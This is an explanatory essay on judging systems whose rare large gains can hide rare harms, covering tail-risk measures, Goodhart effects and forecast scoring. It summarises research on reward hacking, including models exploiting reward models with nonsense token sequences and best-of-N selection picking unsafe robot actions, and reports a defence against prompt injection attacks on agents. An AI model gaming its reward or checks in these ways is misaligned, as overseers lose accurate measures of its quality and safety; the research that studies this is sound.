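MacAskill's rule can fail even without a disaster, because many modest losses can outweigh one success. It works better when people can test a project before committing to it and the test itself does little harm. Bing's ideas show how much this matters. According to the estimates in the 2018 draft, adopting 1,000 of them untested would lower the main measure by about 1.1%. Testing each on 20 million users and adopting only the promising ones would raise it by about 4.6%. The class is harmful or valuable depending on whether anyone tests its members first. (The model ignores any harm to users during the tests, which is reasonable when a test lasts a week or two and the change lasts for years.)

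Failed attempts at a proof also do little direct damage, so hits-based reasoning suits mathematics fairly well. It suits a foreign aid programme or a trading algorithm less well, because much of the harm can happen before anyone knows the result, and dropping the failures afterwards doesn't undo it. In such cases the evaluator has to estimate the harm tail separately, since a short record without disasters is weak evidence that disasters are rare.

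## How rare gains hide rare harms

A trial with a few large gains is harder to judge than an uneventful one, because the gains raise the average and make harms easy to overlook. This happens in several ways, which look different in an evaluation report and need different checks.

### One large gain can cancel many harms

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions. Of these, 9,899 earn $1 each, 100 cause $400 of damage each, and one earns $50,000. The total is +$19,899, so a report that gives only the average shows a profit of about $2 per decision. Without the $50,000 gain, the average is a loss of about $3.

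An evaluator can check whether the sign of the average depends on a single case by removing the largest gain and recomputing, then restoring it and doing the same with the largest harm. The recomputed average isn't a better estimate of the system's value, since a system with a heavy benefit tail may be intended mainly to produce such gains. The check also can't detect harms that didn't occur in the trial. If a trial of the three-outcome system contains one large gain and no loss, removing the gain still leaves an average of +$1.

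Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiveOption*, tested eight language models as traders of options, which are rights to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a set date. They used market data from 2025. One task involved options that expire the same day, and another involved bets around companies' earnings announcements. Only four of the 16 average returns were positive:

| Model | Task | Mean return | Median return | Profitable cases |
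|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Earnings | +0.40% | −0.68% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Same-day | +0.14% | −3.20% | 32% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Same-day | +0.14% | −0.26% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Same-day | +0.11% | −1.68% | 33% |

About a tenth of GPT-OSS-120B's 102 same-day sessions returned 9.8% or more. Removing the best two would be enough to make its average negative.

People who buy options expect many small losses and a few large gains, so a positive mean with a negative median isn't a fault in itself. But the confidence intervals for all four means included zero, and the three same-day means turned negative when Luo and colleagues used realistic trading costs.

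### Gains can be common enough to see when harms are not

The three-outcome system produces large gains five times as often as large losses. About 52% of trials of 10,000 decisions contain at least one large gain and no large loss. A truthful report on such a trial would describe one or more impressive successes and no serious incidents.

To check for this, the evaluator can calculate how rare a harm would have to be for the system to break even. The evaluator should base the size of the harm on what is at stake, not on the worst outcome so far. In a trial with one gain and no loss, the average is about $6 per decision, so a $400,000 loss would cancel the profit if it occurred once in 67,000 decisions. But 10,000 decisions without a loss rule out only loss rates above about one in 3,300 at 95% confidence. Ruling out the break-even rate would take about 200,000 decisions without a loss, 20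 times as many as in the trial.

Ruling out the break-even rate would take about 200,000 decisions without a loss. The actual system would have a 98% chance of producing at least one loss in a trial that long.

### Gains can appear before harms

Suppose each decision brings an immediate benefit of $1 and an average harm of $2 a year later, while the number of decisions grows by 10% a month. The harms that appear this month come from decisions made a year ago, when there were about a third as many. The monthly accounts therefore show about $0.64 of harm and $0.36 of profit per current decision, although each decision eventually loses an average of $1. The accounts will keep showing a profit as long as this growth continues.

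To check whether the evaluation period is long enough, evaluators can group results by the month of the decision and track each group's running total over time. If the totals for the oldest groups are still falling, the period is too short.

According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), the field judges AI trading agents largely by leaderboard profits over hours to days. The paper instead covers six months of activity by two fleets of agents, one of which included 3,505 accounts trading users' own money. Neither fleet showed any ability to predict which way prices would move.

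Some harms are missing from the data because they fall on people the operator doesn't track. This may be the case when all the harms in a report come from one source, such as the operator's complaints log. The evaluator can estimate how many are missing by comparing that source with an independent one. Suppose the log contains 20 harms, a separate survey finds 10, and four appear in both. The log contains 40% of the harms the survey found, so if it contains about the same share of all harms, the total is about 50. This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, but conspicuous harms are likely to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher.

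### A steady record can conceal a rare loss

Suppose a system gains $1 in 99% of months and loses $99 in the other 1%. Its expected value is zero, but it has a 79% chance of making a profit every month for 24 months. If the rare loss were $149, the system would lose 50 cents a month on average and still have the same 79% chance.

A longer record helps only slowly. This system still has a 30% chance of a perfect record over ten years. Over about 25 years, a system that always gains $1 is 20 times as likely as this one to have a perfect record.

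Common measures of risk can make the problem worse. During a perfect run, the observed standard deviation of the monthly results is zero, although the true standard deviation is about $10. A score that divides profit by observed variability will therefore rank this system above competitors whose ordinary fluctuations appear in their records.

Fund managers can exploit this. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models managers whose income depends on investors' beliefs about their skill, meaning their ability to earn "alpha", a return above fair compensation for risk. The managers can secretly make trades that have no alpha but change how their record looks. In a simplified version of the model, the best way to fake skill is to sell insurance against disasters. The manager collects regular premiums, adds some random variation so that investors can't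 recognize the trade, and occasionally suffers a huge loss.

Managers are more tempted when they are impatient and when a good reputation attracts much more money. Those who start well and then disappoint are especially tempted. The model explains the incentive but doesn't measure how many managers act on it. Makarov and Plantin cite separate evidence from Jiang and Kelly that a significant number of hedge funds are exposed to tail risk.

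Their remedy is to delay managers' pay and adjust the payment dates according to cumulative performance, because a manager who gambles can look skilled only for a while. Many hedge funds instead charge a performance fee only on profits above the fund's previous peak. In the model, that fee doesn't generally solve the problem when investors add or withdraw money in response to results.

This can also happen without deception. A developer who repeatedly keeps the version with the steadiest profits may end up with one that has rare, large losses, because none occurred during testing.

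Evaluators can check for hidden harms by examining what a system is doing as well as its results. For a trading system, they can calculate how much its current positions would lose if the market fell by 30%, and ask who is paying for its steady profits and why. For other systems, they can deliberately test rare, dangerous cases.

### When higher returns come with larger drawdowns

A final return may not show even the losses that have already occurred. In another *LiveOption* experiment, Luo and colleagues prevented three models from seeing their own holdings during same-day trading. The mean return rose by 2.4 percentage points, but the average maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak to a later low) rose from 4.4% to 12.4%. An evaluator who looked only at mean returns might conclude that hiding the holdings improved the models' trading.

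The rise in mean return wasn't statistically significant. For all three models, the median change in return was negative and the drawdown increased. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting an agent's return together with its drawdowns and how often it declines to trade.

Higher returns may also come from investing more money. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three technology stocks in the first quarter of 2024. Large models that could commit all their money returned about 30%, with drawdowns of about 12%. When two models could commit only part of their money, the average return was 12.5% and the drawdown was 5.0%. The return was about 2.5 times the drawdown in both cases, so the first group's higher return is weak evidence of better choices. A single quarter also gives little evidence of the largest losses either group could suffer.

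*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) supports this interpretation. Its title contrasts alpha with beta, the return from exposure to the market as a whole. Adding rules to the prompt changed the share of money the agents put into stocks but didn't improve their choice of stocks. Their trades did no better than trades in random stocks from the same sector on the same day. The paper recommends reporting alpha and market exposure with every return, which is a useful check on any claim of trading skill.

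Safeguards can also hide an agent's mistakes. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) reports an experiment with 51 stocks in which models proposed large holdings in stocks that tend to move together. A separate risk control reduced those holdings before the trades took place. The final return depends on both the agent and the control, so the evaluator should record the proposed trades as well as the completed ones.

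### Picking the best result favours lucky gains

Suppose an evaluator compares a steady system that earns $3 on every decision with ten independent harmful systems that all behave like the three-outcome system. The evaluator tests each system on 10,000 decisions and picks the one with the highest average. Any harmful system that has at least one large gain and no loss during its trial averages about $6 or more per decision, so it beats the steady system. The evaluator will pick a harmful system 99.9% of the time.

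The more systems are compared, the better the winner looks. Among 100 copies of the three-outcome system, the best typically has four large gains and no loss, averaging about +$21, even though its true value is −$2.

Retesting the winner on new cases removes much of the luck in its gains but is unlikely to reveal the harm that the first trial missed. A second trial of 10,000 decisions is also likely to contain no loss, and its average would then be around +$6. The evaluator therefore still needs the break-even check.

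A report on a winning system should give the number of candidates tested and the results for all of them. If the systems involve randomness, it should also include repeated runs of each. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of one model that differed only in random seed were separated by more than half the gap between the best and worst models, so a ranking based on one run per model would largely reflect luck.

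### The catastrophic Goodhart theorem

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good when people make it a target. In the simplest mathematical version, a measured score U is the sum of the true value V and an error X. Selecting for a high U favours both high true value and large positive errors. Whether V or X dominates depends largely on the tails of their distributions.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this problem in language models trained on human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution P and the original Q:

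KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely if the original scores have a heavy tail. For any target M and any positive limit ε, some new distribution has a mean score above M and a KL divergence below ε.

The proof raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of those scores is at least t, so together they add at least about c to the mean. The KL cost is roughly

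(c/t) × ln[(c/t)/P(U > t)],

where P(U > t) is the original probability. In a heavy tail, ln(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the scores follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of 1. Making scores above 1,000 occur 1% of the time raises the mean by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 from the original distribution. Making scores above a million occur once in 100,000 answers raises the mean by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If the scores were exponential with a mean of 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 17.

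A report on the second Pareto case would show a much higher average score and almost no change in behaviour. If the true value has a light tail, its average would hardly have changed either, because a small KL divergence limits how much the mean of a light-tailed quantity can change. By the same theorem, if a system's harms have a heavy tail, a small KL divergence places no limit on how much the average harm could rise.

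The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues say this depends on how training proceeds.

They also proved a version for simple selection. Suppose the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Then, as the minimum acceptable score rises, the average true value of the selected cases approaches the average for all cases. "Catastrophic" here means that extreme selection gains nothing, not that it causes a disaster. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected cases grows without limit. When people choose systems by past results, the error is the part of those results that is due to luck.

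Capping the scores prevents their mean from growing without limit, but it can also remove a system's incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit.

### What researchers have found about real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring result in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. They warned that their search was incomplete and that future reward models might have heavier-tailed errors.

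*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The researchers created heavier tails by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With the KL penalty, the training score kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed. A Rényi penalty, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of particular answers, kept the stronger model's score much steadier.

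In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit a reward model with token sequences that need not make sense as text. This produced heavier-tailed scores without any artificial transformation. A light tail on ordinary answers therefore doesn't guarantee a light tail once a model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The evidence is indirect, though, because both experiments used another reward model, not people, to measure true quality.

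Light-tailed errors can also cause trouble if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are normally distributed for mediocre cases and zero for the rest, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre cases. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a worse example, in which low true values tend to come with large, heavy-tailed errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected cases falls towards the minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail weight alone doesn't determine how much damage selection does.

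In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all of which involved writing computer code, answers in the top eighth of scores were less accurate than the average answer. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three others did worse than random choice whenever they had more than one answer to choose from.

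These failures can be hard to see in small tests. If only the top 0.1% of scores are misleading, best-of-N selection will rarely pick one until N approaches 1,000.

Gui and colleagues measure the true quality of the highest-scoring answers separately and limit N if that quality is poor. They chose limits using half the data and tested them on the other half. The limits raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the six problem combinations, compared with always choosing among 32 answers. The reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers predicted the failures almost as well, so the main advantage of examining the top scores is learning where to set the limit.

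Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail of the scores for each prompt and select answers more cautiously when it is heavy. They report better results than with several fixed selection rules. However, their scores have a maximum, and "heavy" means that many answers score close to it, so the estimate isn't a tail index for unlimited gains or harms.

Selection can increase harms even when overall results improve. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which simulated robots chose among possible actions using a deliberately inaccurate verifier, a program that predicts how well and how safely each action will work. Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidate actions from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with safety violations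 from 10.3% to 9.1%.

In one group of difficult tasks involving people, however, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised violations from 10% to 18%. The difference is only four runs out of 50, and Khattar and colleagues picked the group because it showed the effect clearly. A comparison based on the same saved decisions is more convincing. When the robots chose only among actions that the verifier had classified as safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A stricter safety rule based on the same predictions couldn't have caught these actions, so the evaluator needs to check the selected actions independently and report violations separately for each group of tasks.

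## Summary figures that show both tails

A steady system can have the same average outcome as one that a single loss could ruin. Other summary figures can show both tails, but each omits some information, and only some can be checked against later outcomes.

### Exceedance rates

The simplest figure is the exceedance rate, the share of decisions whose benefit or harm exceeds a stated amount. In the three-outcome system, 100 decisions per million gain more than $10,000 and 20 per million lose more than $100,000. An exceedance rate exists even when the tail is too heavy to have a mean, and an evaluator can calculate its confidence interval from the number of cases alone.

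A $400,000 loss and a $400 million loss each count once in the rate of losses above $100,000. A report therefore needs rates at several thresholds, which the evaluator should choose before testing.

### Averages of the worst and best cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average outcome in a stated worst fraction of cases. The corresponding figure for the upper tail is the average outcome in the best fraction. Value at risk (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that CVaR, unlike VaR, depends on how severe the losses beyond that edge are. In the three-outcome system, VaR is +$1 even for the worst 1 in 10,000 decisions, because the large loss is rarer than that.

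The worst 5% of the system's decisions include all of its large losses. One in 50,000 of all decisions is a large loss, which is one in 2,500 of the worst 5%. The other decisions in that group earn $1 each, so the CVaR is −400,000/2,500 + 1 = −$159.

| Fraction of decisions | Average of the worst | Average of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$159 | +$101 |
| 1% | −$799 | +$501 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$7,999 | +$5,001 |
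| 1 in 10,000 | −$79,999 | +$50,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | −$400,000 | +$50,000 |

The 5% CVaR is $159, although no decision loses that amount. It is the expected harm of $8 divided by 0.05, less the $1 gain from an ordinary decision. The version with an $80 million loss once in 10 million decisions has the same 5% CVaR, and so does a system that loses $159 on every twentieth decision. CVaR shows the size of a harm only if the fraction is no larger than the harm's probability, so the evaluator should choose the fraction to match the harm that matters instead of using 5% or 1% by habit.

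Smaller fractions need more data. Even the 5% figure is unreliable in a trial of 10,000 decisions, because it is +$1 if the trial contains no loss and about −$799 if it contains one. When a fraction is too small to measure from the data, the evaluator has to rely on a fitted tail. Deep in a Pareto harm tail, the CVaR is α/(α − 1) times the VaR, which is 3 times if α is 1.5 and 6 times if α is 1.2. If α is 1 or less, the CVaR is infinite at every level.

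### Spectral measures, ratios and dominance

A spectral risk measure replaces CVaR's sharp cut-off with weights that rise towards the worst outcomes. If a share u of cases have a harm of at most Q(u), the measure is

∫ σ(u) Q(u) du from 0 to 1,

where the weight σ(u) is never negative, never decreases and integrates to 1. CVaR for the worst 5% is the special case in which σ is 20 above u = 0.95 and zero below it.

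*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) concludes that CVaR and other spectral measures have the most satisfying properties of the risk measures it compares. But a spectral measure's value can depend largely on its weights. For example, the equally weighted average of the three-outcome system's CVaRs at 5%, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 is a spectral measure. It is about −$29,400, and the 1 in 10,000 level contributes 91% of that. A report that gives a spectral measure should therefore also give its weights.

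Another option is to divide expected gains by expected losses. For the three-outcome system, the ratio is 6/8 = 0.75. It exceeds 1 exactly when the expected value is positive, but it contains no information about the tails. A system that gains $12 half the time and loses $16 the other half also has a ratio of 0.75. In a trial without losses, the ratio has no finite value.

Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions. System A has first-order dominance over system B if, for every amount, A is at least as likely as B to do better than that amount, and more likely for some. Anyone who prefers more to less should then choose A. Second-order dominance requires only that, for every x up to 100, the average of A's worst x% of outcomes is at least as high as B's. Anyone risk-averse should then choose A. Doing nothing has second-order dominance over the three-outcome system, because the average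 of the system's worst x% is negative for every x.

Dominance avoids disputes over weights, but it often can't rank two systems. If system A has the higher mean and also the larger possible loss, neither system dominates. Dominance also depends on the far ends of both tails, so a sample can refute it but can't establish it without assumptions about unobserved outcomes.

### Tail figures in three studies from 2026

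*SHARP* gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models. Three models, two of them among the 11, scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and a formula combined the four scores into one measure of risk. The main result for each model is its CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

The model-level results don't support the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the closest averages, 0.46 and 0.45, and their CVaRs are 3.50 and 3.78. Ranking by CVaR instead of the average swaps these two models and leaves the other nine in place.

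The models differ more in how concentrated their risk is. The worst 5% of prompts account for about 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total risk but only 19% of Llama 3.1 405B's, although Llama's CVaR is five times as high. (Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest risk, was also one of the three judges.)

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a spectral measure to control an AI agent while it works in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*. Before each action, their system samples several possible results, scores how dangerous each would be and calculates a spectral risk. It then compares this risk with the remaining safety budget, which covers all the steps.

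With Llama 3 70B, the share of successful attacks fell from 88% to 44% when attackers put instructions in the user's request, and from 46% to 14% when they hid them in material the agent read. The best of the other defences tested on that model lowered these shares to 71% and 35%. These results are for the whole system, including its scoring rules, so they don't show how much the spectral weights contributed. The weights also can't help with an outcome that the samples miss, and ten samples would miss a one-in-1,000 outcome 99% of the time.

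Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested programs that defend a simulated company network. The study reports both the average score of the worst tenth of episodes and the share of episodes that were catastrophic, and the two figures rank the programs differently:

| Defender | Episodes | Average score | Worst tenth | Catastrophic |
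|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% |
| Acts at random | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% |
| Trained, standard network | 200 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 1.5% |
| Trained, graph network | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% |
| Graph network with limits on disruption | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% |

The random defender scores much better in its worst tenth of episodes than the defender with limits does, but it has far more catastrophes. This is possible because the worst tenth is based on the simulator's security score, while an episode is catastrophic if its average alert level exceeds 8. An episode can have a high alert level without having one of the lowest scores.

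Chance may explain some of the smaller differences, since the 1.5% and 3.5% rates come from 3 and 21 episodes. The catastrophe measure is also questionable because a defender that did nothing never had a catastrophe.

Rate and severity figures can rank systems differently even when they describe the same losses. Suppose one system loses $10,000 on 1% of decisions and another loses $1 million on 0.1%. The first has ten times as many losses above $5,000, but the second's CVaR for the worst 1% of decisions is ten times as bad. A report should therefore identify the variable each tail figure describes and give both a rate and a severity for it.

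### Which figures later outcomes can check

Many tail figures in a report are forecasts, such as "the worst 1% of decisions will lose $800 on average". To compare two forecasts of the same figure, an evaluator can give each a penalty after every outcome and see which has the lower average penalty. This works only if the true value has the lowest expected penalty. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) explains that a figure is elicitable if some penalty rule gives the lowest expected penalty to the true value alone.

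The mean is elicitable because the true mean minimizes expected squared error. Exceedance rates are means of yes-or-no outcomes, so they are elicitable too. Quantiles such as VaR are also elicitable, but with a different penalty.

No penalty for scoring estimates of CVaR by itself always has its lowest expected value at the correct CVaR. Suppose system A loses $100 on every decision, while system B loses $200 on one decision in 20 and nothing on the rest. The worst tenth of decisions loses an average of $100 under either system. If a coin toss decides which system handles each case, 2.5% of cases lose $200 and half lose $100, so the worst tenth loses an average of $125. But the expected penalty for any estimate under this mixture is the average of its expected penalties under A and B. If an estimate of $100 has the lowest expected penalty for both systems, it also has the lowest for the mixture,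 even though the correct value there is $125.

*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) explains how to solve this problem by scoring the two forecasts together. For a loss y and a worst fraction q, let v be the forecast VaR and e the forecast CVaR, which must be positive here. One suitable penalty is

[v + max(y − v, 0)/q]/e + ln e.

The expected value of the bracket is lowest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true CVaR, C. This leaves C/e + ln e, which is lowest when e = C. A report that forecasts a CVaR should therefore also give the VaR, because nobody can score the CVaR forecast properly without it. The same applies to averages of the best cases.

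An elicitable figure can still be hard to check. If a trial of the three-outcome system contains no loss, a forecast of no losses will score better than the truth. The choice of score also matters when data are limited. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, note that different scores can rank the same models differently even if they all favour the truth in the long run, so it makes sense to choose the score before seeing the outcomes.

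### Why no score can verify the tail itself

A forecaster could instead report a whole probability distribution. A scoring rule for distributions is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper rule reliably separates forecasts by their tails.

Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. Mix them to get H = (1 − λ)G + λF, where λ is a small share. However small λ is, H has the heavy tail of F, because far enough out nearly all the extreme cases come from F. Write S(H, G) for the expected penalty of forecasting H when G is true. Because the rule is proper, H must do at least as well as G when H is true. Writing out both sides as mixtures and rearranging gives

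S(H, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

If the expected penalties are finite, the right-hand side goes to zero as λ does. A forecast with completely the wrong tail can therefore score almost as well as the true distribution.

The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the outcome. If λ is one in a million, H's density is at least 99.9999% of G's everywhere, so H's total penalty over a million cases can exceed G's by at most about 1, which is very weak evidence. A similar argument shows that the expected difference in penalty is also at most proportional to λ for the more dangerous mistake of forecasting G when H is true.

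Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that the tail index isn't elicitable and that, under mild conditions, scoring it jointly with other figures doesn't help. They note that high quantiles and CVaR are less extreme properties and easier to score. An evaluator can therefore use a fitted tail index to calculate such figures, but should check the figures, not the index, against later outcomes.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several proper scores at once doesn't avoid the problem. It proposes two direct checks on outcomes above a high threshold. The occurrence check divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the number the forecasts implied. If a forecast gives the three-outcome system's loss a probability of one in 100,000, it implies 10 losses in a million decisions. On average there will be 20, which gives a ratio of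 2. The severity check compares the sizes of the outcomes above the threshold with the sizes the forecasts implied.

They applied these checks to 81,548 rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. Two ways of correcting the forecasts differed by only about 1% on a standard proper score. The one with the slightly better score badly underestimated heavy rain, while the other was much more reliable there, though not perfect. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests adding a penalty for such errors when training a forecasting model, since scores that emphasize extremes don't guarantee reliable tails. All these checks need outcomes above the threshold, so they reveal little about harms larger than any on record.

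### The forecaster's dilemma

If forecasters are judged only on the occasions when a disaster happened, they can do well by always predicting disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this problem with the case of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public beforehand. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

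In one simulation, each of 10,000 outcomes was the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part, another knew only the overall distribution, and a third, the "extremist," knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, largest 5% | Proper score for the upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
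| Knows only the overall distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

Lower is better in every column. The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes are usually large partly because of high noise, which nobody could have predicted, so an honest forecast looks too low for them.

The last column comes from a score that keeps every case but examines only the probabilities that the forecast gave to amounts above a threshold r:

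∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz over all z ≥ r.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. False alarms now carry a penalty, so the extremist ranks last again.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that forecasters who know they will be judged only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate. Incident reviews create this incentive when reviewers ask only who predicted the incident. It is safer to review every case in which someone gave a warning, whether or not anything happened, because grouping cases by forecast doesn't cause the same bias. Judging forecasters only on the greatest successes similarly rewards hype about benefits.

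### A model results table

Suppose two systems each earn $1 on every decision. System A also gains $5,000 once in 1,000 decisions and loses $4,000 once in 1,000. System B gains $500,000 once in 100,000 and loses $4 million once in a million. Both have an expected value of +$2 per decision. The table shows a trial in which each system made a million decisions and every rare outcome occurred exactly as often as expected. The 95% intervals treat the sizes of the rare outcomes as known.

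| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average per decision | +$2 | +$2 |
| Average benefit (95% interval) | $6 ($5.70 to $6.30) | $6 ($3.40 to $10.20) |
| Average harm (95% interval) | $4 ($3.80 to $4.30) | $4 ($0.10 to $22) |
| Ratio of gains to losses | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gains above $1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Gains above $100,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Losses above $1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Losses above $1 million | 0 | 1 |
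| Average of the best 5% | +$101 | +$101 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −$79 | −$79 |
| Average of the best 1 in 10,000 | +$5,000 | +$50,000 |
| Average of the worst 1 in 10,000 | −$4,000 | −$40,000 |
| Worst decision | −$4,000 | −$4 million |

The counts and the averages over rarer outcomes distinguish the two systems, but the average, the ratio and the 5% figures do not. The intervals show that the trial measured A's harm well but barely measured B's. Under the true probabilities, A has second-order stochastic dominance over B, so a risk-averse person should prefer A.

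About 37% of trials of this length would contain no large loss by system B. In those trials, its estimated average harm would be zero and its average result about +$6. If the evaluator knows that no loss can exceed $4 million, the entry for average harm should instead be "between $0 and $12".

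## Whether rare gains can justify rare harms

Suppose engineers halve the frequency of the three-outcome system's large loss, to once in 100,000 decisions. The expected value of the improved system is 1 + 5 − 4 = +$2 per decision. Many people would say that this justifies its rare harms, because the gains outweigh them on average. Their argument needs four premises:

- The expected value exists.
- The system makes enough decisions for its actual results to come close to the expected value.
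- A single scale can measure both gains and harms.
- It doesn't matter who receives the gains and who suffers the harms.

### When there is no expected value

In 2004, the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives $2^n/n if n is odd and pays $2^n/n if n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
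|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +$2.00 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2.00 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +$2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4.00 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +$6.40 | +1/5 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −$10.67 | −1/6 |

In this order, the last column adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, or about $0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, the same terms add up to about $1.04. We can reach any other total, such as $10, by adding gains until the sum passes $10, then losses until it falls below $10, and repeating. We never run out of either, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. The swings around $10 shrink towards zero because the terms do.

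*Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) argues that decision theory is rightly sensitive to the order of outcomes. But Nover and Hájek see nothing in the game that favours one order over another, and the possible outcomes of a real system have no natural order either.

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran proposes valuing the game at its "weak expectation" of $0.69. After enough plays, the average payoff is very probably close to this figure. But it never settles there, and with continued play it will eventually reach arbitrarily high and low values. Even after a million plays, there is about a 6% chance that a single payoff has moved the average by more than $1.

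Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that "very probably" means ignoring some unlikely outcomes, and that the choice of which to ignore determines the answer. Ignoring the worst outcomes makes the game infinitely good, and ignoring the best makes it infinitely bad. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

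Sprenger and Heesen's solution is to assume that utility, the value a person places on an outcome, has an upper and a lower limit. Every game then has an expected utility. People may disagree about a single play, but they come to agree that the average over many plays is worth $0.69. The assumption is plausible for money, since nobody could find much use for a second trillion dollars. It is much less plausible for harm to other people, because it implies that beyond some point, further deaths hardly matter.

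Stochastic dominance can guide some choices between options that have no expected value. The Altadena game adds $1 to every payoff of the Pasadena game, so it has first-order dominance over the Pasadena game and is the better choice. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that people may rationally choose any option that no other option dominates. On this view, they may take either the Altadena game or a certain $100. Dominance can therefore show that a change improves a system with two very heavy tails, but it will rarely show that the system is worth using.

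Real payoffs are limited, so the expected value exists, but it depends on how much each side can pay. The Pasadena game is worth about $1.13 to a player who can win up to $1 billion and lose at most $1,000. If we swap those limits, it is worth about 26 cents.

### The dismal theorem

Expected harm can also be infinite because of how people value losses. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) studies how much a society should give up now to have slightly more in an uncertain future. He assumes that an extra dollar in the future is worth c^(−η), where c is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, the dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to 1% of today's level.

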